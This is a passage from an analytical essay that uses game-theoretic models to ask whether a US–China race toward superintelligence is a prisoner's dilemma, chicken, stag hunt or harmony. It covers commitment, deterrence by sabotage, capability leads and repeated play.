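A second racer probably adds to the danger. A country racing alone can afford to pause if a safety test goes badly, but one with a rival close behind may lose the race if it pauses. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage argues that fierce competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety, and that companies are already doing so. War is another possible danger. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race would speed up the automation of warfare, leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and make the balance of power harder to judge.

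One change to the LessWrong model allows for this. The change is an extension of that model, not something its author proposed. Let p be the chance of disaster when one country races, and q the chance when both do. T, R and S keep their old formulas, and the payoff from a mutual race becomes:

P = (1 − q)(W + L)/2 + qD

With the earlier stakes, victory is worth 1, defeat −1 and disaster −9. If a lone race carries a 5% risk of disaster, a country that yields while its rival races gets S = −0.95 − 0.45 = −1.40. If both race, the chances of victory and defeat cancel, so each country gets P = −9q, where q is the risk of disaster in a mutual race. Racing is therefore worse than yielding to a rival that races when q is above about 15.6%.

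| Payoff | q = 5% | q = 15.6% | q = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (races alone) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| R (both hold back) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S (holds back alone) | −1.40 | −1.40 | −1.40 |
| P (both race) | −0.45 | −1.40 | −2.25 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Boundary | Chicken |

When q is 25%, a country whose rival is racing gets −2.25 by racing too and −1.40 by holding back, so it holds back. If the rival holds back, the country gets 0.50 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it races.

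For the game to be chicken, the danger therefore has to more than triple when the second country joins the race. Adding a second project would not raise it enough by itself. If each project had an independent 5% chance of causing disaster, the combined chance would be 9.75%, and the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. The rest of the increase would have to come from the rivalry, through greater haste or a catastrophic war.

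A similar change turns RAND's model into a game of chicken. In the earlier example, one country racing alone lowered both countries' payoffs by 5. The race becomes chicken if their payoffs fall by more than 17 when both race.

Chicken also requires a lone race to be fairly safe. With these stakes, T is above R only if p is below 10%, which leaves four possibilities:

| | Second racer adds little danger | Second racer adds a lot of danger |
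|---|---|---|
| **Lone race below 10%** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| **Lone race above 10%** | Stag hunt | Harmony |

If p is 15% and q is 30%, for instance, holding back is better whatever the rival does. Chicken is therefore the wrong model for someone who thinks advanced AI is very dangerous in anyone's hands. It suits someone who thinks one careful leader would probably be safe but two governments racing each other would not.

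How bad defeat would be matters a great deal here, although it made no difference to whether the LessWrong race was a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. If defeat is worth −5 instead of −1, a mutual race has to carry about a 46% risk of disaster before yielding is better. A government that thinks its rival's victory would be as bad as disaster can never have chicken payoffs, because yielding would be no better for it than disaster. The United States is in this position in Katzke and Futerman's example, where it regards Chinese dominance as being as bad as losing control of AI.

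### Commitment and brinkmanship

*Great Power Rivalry in the 21st Century* (Löchel and Tang, 2024) describes the economist Thomas Schelling's work on commitment in crises. Schelling argued that a player can gain by giving up its freedom to retreat. The usual illustration is a driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window. He can no longer swerve, so if the other driver has seen this, that driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

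The rival doesn't need to be certain that the commitment is real. When q is 25%, China gains 0.50 by racing if the United States holds back and loses 0.85 by racing if the United States races. It should therefore yield if it thinks the chance that the United States will race is above 0.50/(0.50 + 0.85), or 37%. If q were 50%, the loss would be 3.10 and the threshold would drop to 14%. A more dangerous mutual race makes China more willing to yield to a threat it doubts, but it also makes the threat less credible, because the United States would suffer the same disaster.

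A government can't irrevocably commit itself to the AI race, because building the most advanced systems takes years of spending, and it can cut the spending or tighten the rules at any point. But it can make retreat embarrassing. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that the United States will go on leading China. They also cite a congressional commission that called in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Such statements could work as commitments in chicken, but a government in a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock might say the same things simply because it intended to race.

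Some threats are too terrible for anyone to carry out on purpose. Schelling's answer was a "threat that leaves something to chance". In this strategy, known as brinkmanship, a government keeps taking steps that make disaster more likely until somebody backs down. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. An AI race could work in a similar way if each government dropped more safety tests as the other drew level. Each step would make an accident more likely, though neither government wanted one.

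A state's commitments are easier to believe if it has a reputation for resolve. Snyder and Diesing's book on international crises describes much of the bargaining as each side trying to convince the other of its resolve. A poor reputation can be dangerous even when a threat is sincere. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action, so Washington might mistake a real one for a bluff.

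### Would a large American lead make China yield?

A lead on its own doesn't make China yield, though one hope behind an American push for dominance is that China would give up once it was too far behind to win. Suppose that China has only a 10% chance of winning a mutual race that doesn't end in disaster. If the second racer adds no danger, China still does slightly better by racing (−1.21) than by yielding (−1.40), because racing gives it a small chance of victory and the danger is the same either way.

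But a lead does reduce how much extra danger it takes to make the trailing country yield. China now yields if a mutual race carries more than about a 7.3% risk of disaster, rather than 15.6%. At 10%, a mutual race gives China −1.62 and the United States −0.18, and either country would get −1.40 by yielding. The United States therefore races whatever China does. Only China has chicken payoffs, and in the only equilibrium the United States races and China holds back.

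This is about the best case for hoping that China would yield, and it is fragile. If China values defeat at −5 instead of −1, it gets −4.86 by racing and −5.20 by yielding, so it races. The more China believes that superintelligence would give the winner lasting dominance, the less reason it has to yield.

When the two countries are closer together in the race, both may have chicken payoffs, and then both can commit at the same time. Washington might start a crash programme to show that it won't stop, just after Beijing has done the same. Each commitment then comes too late to change the other government's decision. At a q of 25%, each country gets −2.25, whereas mutual restraint would have given each 0. A commitment works only if it comes first and the rival learns of it in time. A secret programme therefore can't persuade a rival to hold back, and each government has a reason to commit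 early, before anyone knows much about how dangerous the technology is.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Instead of racing or yielding, a government that is losing the race may try to stop its rival's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect governments to do this. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could overpower its rivals, and that a state which lost control of it would endanger them too. In either case, rivals would have a reason to intervene, by anything from covert interference to physical attack. If every state expected this, none would dare to bid for dominance.

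Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the resemblance is limited. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas sabotage would come before the superintelligence existed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a country that had lost the race would have no credible way to strike back, so waiting might not be possible.

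The threat of sabotage lowers T. Suppose sabotage works half the time and, when it does, the racer loses only its project, leaving it no worse off than under mutual restraint. T then falls from 0.50 to 0.25, and racing alone is still worth trying. Even sabotage that always worked would only lower T to 0, the payoff from mutual restraint. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues made much the same objection without numbers. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they say that a state that halts its own programme loses about as much as one that is attacked.

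Sabotage deters racing if it brings further losses, such as wasted spending or a risk of war. If these losses came to 0.60 each time sabotage succeeded, T would be −0.05 and there would be no temptation to race alone. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. Sabotage could therefore slow a race even if it failed to prevent it.

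A reliable threat of this kind would penalize racing, so the race would no longer be a game of chicken. But the threat may not be reliable, because the country attacked first can fight back. Delaney splits the argument into three claims, assuming the United States is ahead. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of the whole sequence.

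Delaney's last claim describes a game of chicken in which the collision would be a war. Löchel and Tang similarly model US–China economic and technological competition, including over AI, as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and military conflict as chicken. They conclude that the military conflict will probably stay latent because both countries have so much to lose from open war.

It isn't clear which country would give way. Delaney expects China to take large risks to protect its sovereignty, while he doubts that American voters care much about dominating the world. China could also make it easier for the United States to back down by offering to limit Chinese AI. But American leaders might see backing down as weakness. Delaney notes that people who want the United States to race should want it to commit credibly to severe retaliation. That would be a standard move in chicken, but if China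 had already committed itself to stopping the project, the two countries could end up in a conflict that neither wants.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a state would risk war over a rival's AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear-armed rival over computer research that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think a government might still accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did during the Cuban Missile Crisis, if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

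A government may not be able to monitor a rival's AI progress well enough, which is a serious problem for deterrence by sabotage. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a country with poor monitoring could miss an advance that let its rival dominate, or attack because it mistook ordinary activity for a threat. *Refining MAIM* is from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Its conditions for deterrence include a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond when a rival crosses it, and it finds that the proposal for deterrence by sabotage falls short.

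Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither country could destroy the hundreds of relevant sites in the other without nuclear weapons. He also fears that each side would become almost paranoid about the other and be ready to attack on ambiguous evidence.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their proposal does have a red line, which is crossed when AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, leaving time to respond. They also argue that a threat can deter without being precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be.

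That example is less reassuring than it looks, because a change inside a rival's research programme may be harder to notice than a failed power grid. Ambiguity works when it makes the other side cautious, but in chicken it can also lead a confident government to continue past the point at which its rival has decided to fight. Hendrycks and Khoja argue more convincingly that much of this danger comes with any race to superintelligence, since a frightened government might attack even if no one had written a doctrine of deterrence.

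Better protection for AI projects might not make the confrontation safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to covert sabotage, the only threat left would be open military attack. Rivals would lose the milder steps that might have let them show how serious they were before risking a war.

To avoid the confrontation altogether, Mazarr proposes that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each make its own society and AI industry harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over trying to win or slow the race. Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving through many small, uneven steps, as he expects. If he is right, there may be no single moment when one country must stop the other or submit. In the RAND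 collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI won't free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation, which would make losing the race less frightening. But leaders act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller notes in the same collection, so a false belief that a rival is about to escape retaliation could still start a war.

### Root's sequence of games

In the account by Hendrycks and colleagues, the prospect of sabotage keeps countries from racing, but in Root's opening prisoner's dilemma, both countries end up sabotaging each other. Root's game is not chicken, because sabotage is the better choice whatever the rival does. A country that expects sabotage therefore sabotages too, whereas a chicken player who expects the rival to hold firm would give way.

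Root's next additions, which include repeated play and preemptive strikes, strengthen the incentive to compete. The incentives in preemption differ from those in chicken, though the two are easy to confuse because both involve a crisis and the threat of force. In chicken, a driver has a reason to swerve if he is sure the other car won't, whereas a state that expects a certain attack has a reason to strike first. If both states would prefer peace and would strike only out of fear, their situation is closer to a stag hunt. A show of resolve that would win a game of chicken could then cause the attack it was meant to prevent.

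Root's last model, in which cooperation becomes possible, adds accumulating risks such as misuse and the spread of dangerous technology. These risks could make a mutual race worse than yielding, as in chicken. But cooperation is easier to explain if they also make racing alone worse than mutual cooperation, so that T falls below R. Otherwise, each country still hopes the other will yield, however bad a mutual race would be.

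## What changes when one country is ahead?

Most of the examples so far gave the two countries the same payoffs and an equal chance of winning. When one country is ahead, the two may be playing different games. The leader can be more careful because it may win anyway, while the country behind may see cutting corners as its only hope.

### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of a race to build the first very powerful AI, in which taking more care slows a team down. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.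 Full safety corresponds to holding back, and lower levels correspond to racing harder.

A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, the first team gets 1 minus its *enmity* towards that team. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, one is 0.2 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the laggard can overtake it by choosing just under 0.6. The laggard would then expect about 0.6 from winning, compared with 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 from losing, so it overtakes. To stay ahead, the leader has to lower its own safety level to 0.4. At that level the laggard expects 0.2 whether or not it overtakes, and the leader wins with a 60% chance of disaster.

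In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This leader would be completely safe with a lead of 0.5, or with a lead of 0.2 if enmity were no more than 0.2.

Capability matters in another way too. If µ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. Putting numbers into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these probabilities of disaster:

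| µ | Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer, and extra teams usually make it more dangerous. More surprisingly, the two hostile teams in the first row take no risks when they know nothing about their capabilities, and the danger rises as they learn more.

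If each team knows only its own capability, it takes large risks only when that capability is low, so the winner is reckless only when every team is weak. If all the capabilities are public, the winner is reckless whenever the runner-up is close behind. Both situations become rarer as µ grows, but the chance that every team is weak shrinks faster, so public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when µ is large. In the last row, however, where there is less enmity and a narrower range of capabilities, public knowledge is safer.

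Inspections pose a problem for treating the AI race as a stag hunt. They can reassure each country that the other is holding back, but they may also show two close rivals how close they are. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also undermine the trust an agreement needs.

### When knowing about the rival helps

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model and found that the warning about information holds only in some races. The number m measures how *decisive* a race is, meaning how reliably a better score wins. In a race between two states, the state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 62% of the time if m is 5, and 73% if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the effect of luck shrinks to zero and the model becomes the same as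 the original.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety improves a country's odds of winning by more. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge if m, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6, and safer if m is below that. When luck matters a lot, close rivals gain less by sacrificing safety. Public knowledge then does more good than harm, because a weak state can see that it is too far behind for a gamble to be worthwhile.

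Historical cases studied by Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that knowing who is ahead can either prevent a race or speed it up. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the United States would think it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. But the United States responded by building its own as fast as it could, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the truth might have prevented this race. In contrast, the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, sped up the American satellite programme by showing that the Soviet Union really was slightly ahead. President Eisenhower had given the programme a low priority, but now hurried it along.

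These cases illustrate the theory rather than test it, since the authors chose them to fit and had no way to measure m. The early history of the atomic bomb is more useful because it suggests how m might change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries still published important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident about what building a bomb would require. Spending rose steeply, and safety got less attention relative to speed. If AI follows the same course, openness about capabilities will help most while nobody knows what works, and could become dangerous near the end of the race.

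### Four thresholds and four worlds

In these models, countries choose how much safety to sacrifice, which makes it hard to say which of the simple games they are in. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, go back to two moves while keeping the lead and the luck. Two states compete to build superintelligence, and four quantities describe their situation:

- Δ is the capability gap, or how far the leader is ahead.
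- W is the winner's advantage. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does.
- C is the cost of uncontrolled AI. Both countries get −C if the winner loses control.
- σ is uncertainty. The larger it is, the more luck decides the race.

A country that races has a safety level of 0.85, so if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A country that holds back has a safety level of 1 and no such risk. Racing improves a country's odds of winning as much as an extra 0.15 of capability would.

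Roussel and colleagues call holding back a moratorium, but in their equations one of the countries builds superintelligence even if both hold back, so the option is really a perfectly careful slowdown. They also describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, though one of the two countries always wins. σ is actually the reciprocal of Emery-Xu's m, so a σ of 0.1 is the same as an m of 10.

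Let v be a country's chance of winning when both make the same move. For the leader, v = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), and the laggard has the rest. Let b = 0.15/σ, which measures how much racing improves the odds. A country holds back against a rival that holds back if

C ≥ W(1 − v)(1 − exp(−b))/0.15 − 1

and against a rival that races if

C ≥ 0.85W(1 − v)(exp(b) − 1)/0.15 − 1.

There are four thresholds in all, because v is different for the leader and the laggard. Roussel and colleagues combine them into four "worlds", which they define by the Nash equilibria:

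- In *safe harmony*, the only equilibrium is for both countries to hold back.
- In *trust*, either mutual restraint or a mutual race is an equilibrium, as in a stag hunt.
- In *preemption*, the only equilibrium is for both to race.
- In *subversion*, the leader holds back and the laggard races.

### Two countries level with each other

If W = 1, so that the loser gets nothing, and σ = 0.1, then b is 1.5 and the two thresholds simplify to 5.18(1 − v) − 1 and 19.73(1 − v) − 1. When the countries are level, v is 0.5 for both, so the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9.

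| Payoff | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (races alone) | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| R (both hold back) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| P (both race) | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |
| S (holds back alone) | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Harmony |

When C is below 1.6, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each holds back regardless of what the other does. In the LessWrong stakes, victory was worth 1, defeat −1 and disaster −9. These correspond to a C of 4, because the gap between defeat and disaster (8) was four times the gap between victory and defeat (2).

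Restraint becomes easier if losing is less harmful or luck matters more. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, they drop to about 0.8 and 2.2.

Harmony is possible here, unlike in RAND's model and the LessWrong model, because a second racer adds some danger. A country racing alone wins 82% of the time and loses control in 15% of those cases, so the total risk of losing control is about 12%. If both race, the risk is 15%. When C is large enough, avoiding the extra risk of about three percentage points is worth more than a better chance of winning.

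Chicken never appears. For a country to have chicken payoffs, C would have to be below the first threshold and above the second, which is possible only if σ is above about 0.92. Luck would then matter so much that racing alone would raise a country's chance of winning only from 50% to 54%. For countries that are level, both thresholds would be −0.5 or lower, so chicken would require a negative C, which means that a government would rather lose control of superintelligence than see its rival build it safely. For any government that regards disaster as worse than defeat, the game at that level of luck is harmony.

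### A leader and a laggard

Now suppose one country is 0.2 ahead, with W still 1 and σ still 0.1. If both make the same move, the leader wins 88% of the time. Putting 0.88 and 0.12 into the formulas gives very different thresholds for the two countries:

| | Holds back against restraint if C is above | Holds back against a racer if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Either country, when level | 1.6 | 8.9 |
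| Leader | −0.4 | 1.35 |
| Laggard | 3.6 | 16.4 |

If C is 2, it is above both of the leader's thresholds and below both of the laggard's. The payoffs confirm this:

| Payoff when C = 2 | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| T (races alone) | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| R (both hold back) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| P (both race) | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| S (holds back alone) | 0.51 | −0.26 |

The leader is in a harmony game. It does better by holding back, whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and racing would only add danger. The laggard is in a prisoner's dilemma, because it does better by racing, whatever the leader does. The result is called subversion: the leader holds back while the laggard races, and the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%.

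In Jervis's terms, the country that is behind has an offensive incentive to race, and the leader does not. This reverses the common picture, in which the stronger country wants to break away.

A lead can make mutual restraint more or less likely. When C is 2, evenly matched countries are in a stag hunt and could both hold back if they trusted each other, but a lead of 0.2 makes the laggard race. When C is 4, evenly matched countries could still race out of mistrust. With a lead of 0.2, the leader is sure to hold back, so the laggard, which has stag hunt payoffs, can safely hold back too, and mutual restraint is the only equilibrium.

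If C is only 1, the leader has stag hunt payoffs and the laggard has prisoner's dilemma payoffs. The laggard races, so the leader races too. This counts as preemption even though only the laggard is in a prisoner's dilemma. With these values of σ and danger, the two countries can't both have stag hunt payoffs once the gap exceeds about 0.13, where the leader has a 79% chance of winning if both make the same move.

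### Making policy for two games at once

Advice based on a single game can fail when the two countries are playing different games. In the subversion example, the leader gains nothing by promising to hold back, because the laggard already expects restraint and plans to exploit it. Threatening to race doesn't help either, because the laggard would race anyway and the leader would be worse off if it carried out the threat.

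Changing the laggard's payoffs could lead it to hold back. The laggard gains only 0.09 by racing while the leader holds back, compared with both holding back, so a slightly larger expected penalty for racing would be enough. The laggard would also hold back if the leader could guarantee it a payoff of about 0.35 after losing, instead of 0. This guarantee reduces W, and the laggard's first threshold falls below 2 once W is below about 0.66.

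The leader has good reason to offer something, since it gains 0.37 if the laggard holds back, but it is hard to make the offer believable. Stafford and Trager's preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution* (2022), points out that a leader that makes regular payments to the laggard to hold back will stop paying once it is too far ahead to catch. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. The paper suggests that the leader instead share some of its technology in return for the laggard giving up the most dangerous research. The laggard then stays close enough to start racing again if the leader cheats. The proposal is based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power.

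When the prize is large, the deal may work only if the gap between the countries is neither too small nor too big. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race. If it is two behind, both countries accept the deal. If it is three or more behind, the leader no longer sees it as enough of a threat to justify the deal.

### Would a leader really hold back?

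The leader holds back in the subversion example, but in the earlier analysis of chicken, a large American lead gave the United States a reason to race whatever China did. The results differ because the chicken analysis used the LessWrong model, where a country that holds back doesn't build superintelligence and so can't win. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader that holds back while the laggard races still wins 62% of the time. So even if their prediction is right, it shows only that a leader might agree to be careful, not that it would agree to stop development.

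The prediction also relies on a limit to how recklessly the laggard can behave. Racing is worth 0.15 of extra capability, which is less than the leader's advantage of 0.2. If racing instead meant cutting safety to 0.5, it would be worth 0.5 of extra capability, and a leader that held back would win only about 5% of the time. With C at 2, the leader would then race against a laggard that raced. (The laggard would no longer want to race alone, because the danger would be too great, so both countries would be in a stag hunt.)

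*Racing to the Precipice* has no such limit, and it predicts a much higher risk of disaster for the same stakes. A W of 1 and a C of 2 correspond to an enmity of one third. The leader's safety level is therefore 0.2 divided by one third, or 0.6, which means the leader accepts a 40% chance of disaster to stay ahead.

The size of the danger also matters. Roussel and colleagues set it at 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers. If it were below about 12%, and racing still boosted a country's chances by the same amount, a leader with a C of 2 would race as well as the laggard. A safer technology can therefore raise the total risk of disaster. At 15%, only the laggard races, and it wins 38% of the time, so the total risk is about 6%. At 10%, both countries race and the total risk is 10%.

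*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, describes the same perverse effect in a race that lasts many rounds. In each round, a state can use the technology it has or wait until it understands it better. A laggard that would hate to lose may gamble while it is behind but still has a chance. If it catches up, it may become more careful, because it can then get the same performance more safely. It tends to give up if it is hopelessly far behind.

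But Stafford and colleagues are less confident that the leader will be patient, because it may take risks of its own to end the race before a desperate laggard causes a disaster. The model by Roussel and colleagues gives the leader little reason to do this, since a racing laggard in it is no more dangerous than a racing leader. Suppose instead that each country puts the danger from its own racing at 15%, but the leader puts the danger from the laggard's racing at 30%. With C at 2, the leader expects 0.41 from racing and 0.40 from holding back, so it races. American officials who thought Chinese developers were careless could reason this way, and so could Chinese officials if China were ahead.

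That example drops the assumption that both governments hold the same beliefs. The assumption matters most for the laggard, because it takes more fear to make the laggard hold back. With a gap of 0.2, mutual restraint is the only equilibrium if the leader's estimate of C is above 1.35 and the laggard's is above 3.6. If the laggard's estimate fell to 2, it would race, however high the leader's estimate was.

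Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, and the declaration 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit. This is decent evidence that concern has grown, but most of it comes from the United States and Britain, and expressions of concern don't show how a government would weigh disaster against defeat. If China is behind, its leaders' estimate matters most, and Chan's account of Chinese policymakers suggests that their estimate may be low.

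A government may also be unsure how far ahead or behind it is. Roussel and colleagues, citing Armstrong and colleagues, expect this uncertainty to make restraint easier. Work by Emery-Xu and colleagues suggests that this is likely only in a decisive race. If luck plays a large part, a weak country that doesn't know how weak it is may gamble when it would otherwise have given up.

Finally, each country in the model by Roussel and colleagues chooses only once. A leader that holds back can't change its mind if it finds the laggard racing, although a real government could. The model may therefore overstate the risk of holding back for the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that a lead gives the leader time to respond, because the follower has to catch up first. But the leader can use that time only if it notices what its rival is doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026)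 models AI companies whose newest systems stay hidden until they deploy them. The longer the systems stay hidden, the bigger the lead a company can build before its rival reacts, and the more tempting it is to break an agreement to go slowly.

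## What changes when the race runs for years?

In most of the models so far, each country chooses once. Real governments can revise their AI policies every year, so each can make its restraint next year depend on what the other does this year. This can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided the contest lasts long enough for the other country to respond.

### How repetition can sustain restraint

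Suppose the United States and China play the original prisoner's dilemma every year, with T at 4, R at 3, P at 2 and S at 1. Each follows a *grim trigger* strategy: it holds back until the other country races, then races forever. Each country gets 3 a year while both hold back. If one breaks the strategy by racing first, it gets 4 that year and 2 in every later year, so it gains 1 once and then loses 1 a year.

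If the game always has an 80% chance of continuing for another year, a country can expect four more years after the current one. A country that cheats then gains 1 and loses 4. If the chance is 50%, the country can expect only one more year, and the gain equals the loss. In general, the grim trigger sustains restraint if the chance of another round is above (T − R)/(T − P). The chance has to be higher for a government that cares less about later years than about this one.

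Repetition makes this prisoner's dilemma look more like a stag hunt. At 80%, each country can expect a total of 15 if both use the grim trigger and 10 if both race every year. A country that always races against a grim trigger gets 12, and its rival gets 9. Each country therefore does best by matching the other's strategy, and they can still end up racing every year.

Other conditional strategies are more forgiving. A country playing *tit for tat* holds back at first and then copies its rival's last move, so a rival that stops racing can restore cooperation. But if both countries play tit for tat and one mistakes restraint for racing, they can take turns punishing each other.

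Under a general result called the *folk theorem*, players can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if they care enough about the future and the game has no known last round. Abraham and colleagues cite a 1986 version by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin. The theorem proves only that cooperation is possible, and repetition doesn't always help. In Root's model, it strengthened the incentive to compete.

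Cooperation breaks down if both countries know which round is last. Neither can punish the other for racing in that round, so both race. Holding back in the round before can't prevent this, so they race then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

An AI race may have a last round, though probably neither country knows when it will come. If the first country to build decisive AI can dominate its rival, the rival will never get the chance to punish it for cheating. A country might therefore cheat in the hope that this round will be the last.

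### RAND's repeated model

Abraham and colleagues extend their one-shot model into a repeated game with an uncertain end. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries play again. Otherwise, it arrives and the game ends with the one-shot payoffs. A is still the gain from finishing first, B the gain from finishing second, x the chance that a country holding back beats a racing rival, and c the danger from racing.

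In rounds without AGI, each country gets an interim return from ordinary progress in AI:

| A country's interim return | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | C | E |
| **Country races** | F | D |

If both countries use the grim trigger, restraint holds when

c + (C − D) × p/(1 − p) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side is what a country loses by cheating. Once cooperation ends, both countries race until AGI arrives, so the danger c certainly applies. They also get D instead of C in each round of waiting, and p/(1 − p) is the expected number of those rounds. The right side is what the cheat gains. Its one-round head start improves its chance of winning only if AGI arrives in that round. If AGI doesn't arrive, the cheat gets F instead of D for one round.

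This example reuses the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with A = 100, B = 40, x = 0.3 and c = 5, in which the head start is worth 12 if AGI arrives. It assumes that the interim returns form a smaller prisoner's dilemma, with F = 4, C = 3, D = 2 and E = 1, and that each round lasts a year.

| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.57 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for AGI | 10 years | 2.3 years | 1.25 years |
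| Payoff from continued restraint | 97 | 74 | 70.75 |
| Payoff from cheating now | 86 | 74 | 75.5 |
| Result | Restraint can hold | Boundary | Both race |

When p is 0.9, there is only a 10% chance that AGI will arrive during the head start. Cheating gains 1.2 from better odds of winning and 1.8 from interim returns, but loses 5 from danger and 9 from forgone returns. When p is 0.2, cheating gains 9.6 from better odds and 0.4 from interim returns, while the losses total only 5.25.

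An agreement that could last while AGI is ten years away may collapse when AGI is about a year away, even if the prize and the danger stay the same. Its survival depends on when the governments expect AGI. If both came to believe that AGI was imminent, they could abandon the agreement years before anyone could build it.

### When a long wait doesn't help

Long timelines favour restraint only if C is higher than D, meaning that years of mutual restraint are better than years of mutual racing. That isn't obvious. Military advances may cancel out when both countries make them, but better medicines and software don't, and racing might produce more of those too. If C were 2 and D were 3 in the example, restraint would fail at every value of p.

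Length alone isn't enough either. Abraham and colleagues also analyse countries that pick one move and stick to it until AGI arrives. Holding back is then the better reply to restraint only if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c < (C − F) × p/(1 − p).

In the example, the left side is 7 and the right side is always negative, because racing alone brings a higher interim return than mutual restraint. Each country would therefore race no matter how long the wait is. A long race favours restraint in the grim trigger case because the rival can respond to cheating, and the country that cheated has time to suffer from the response.

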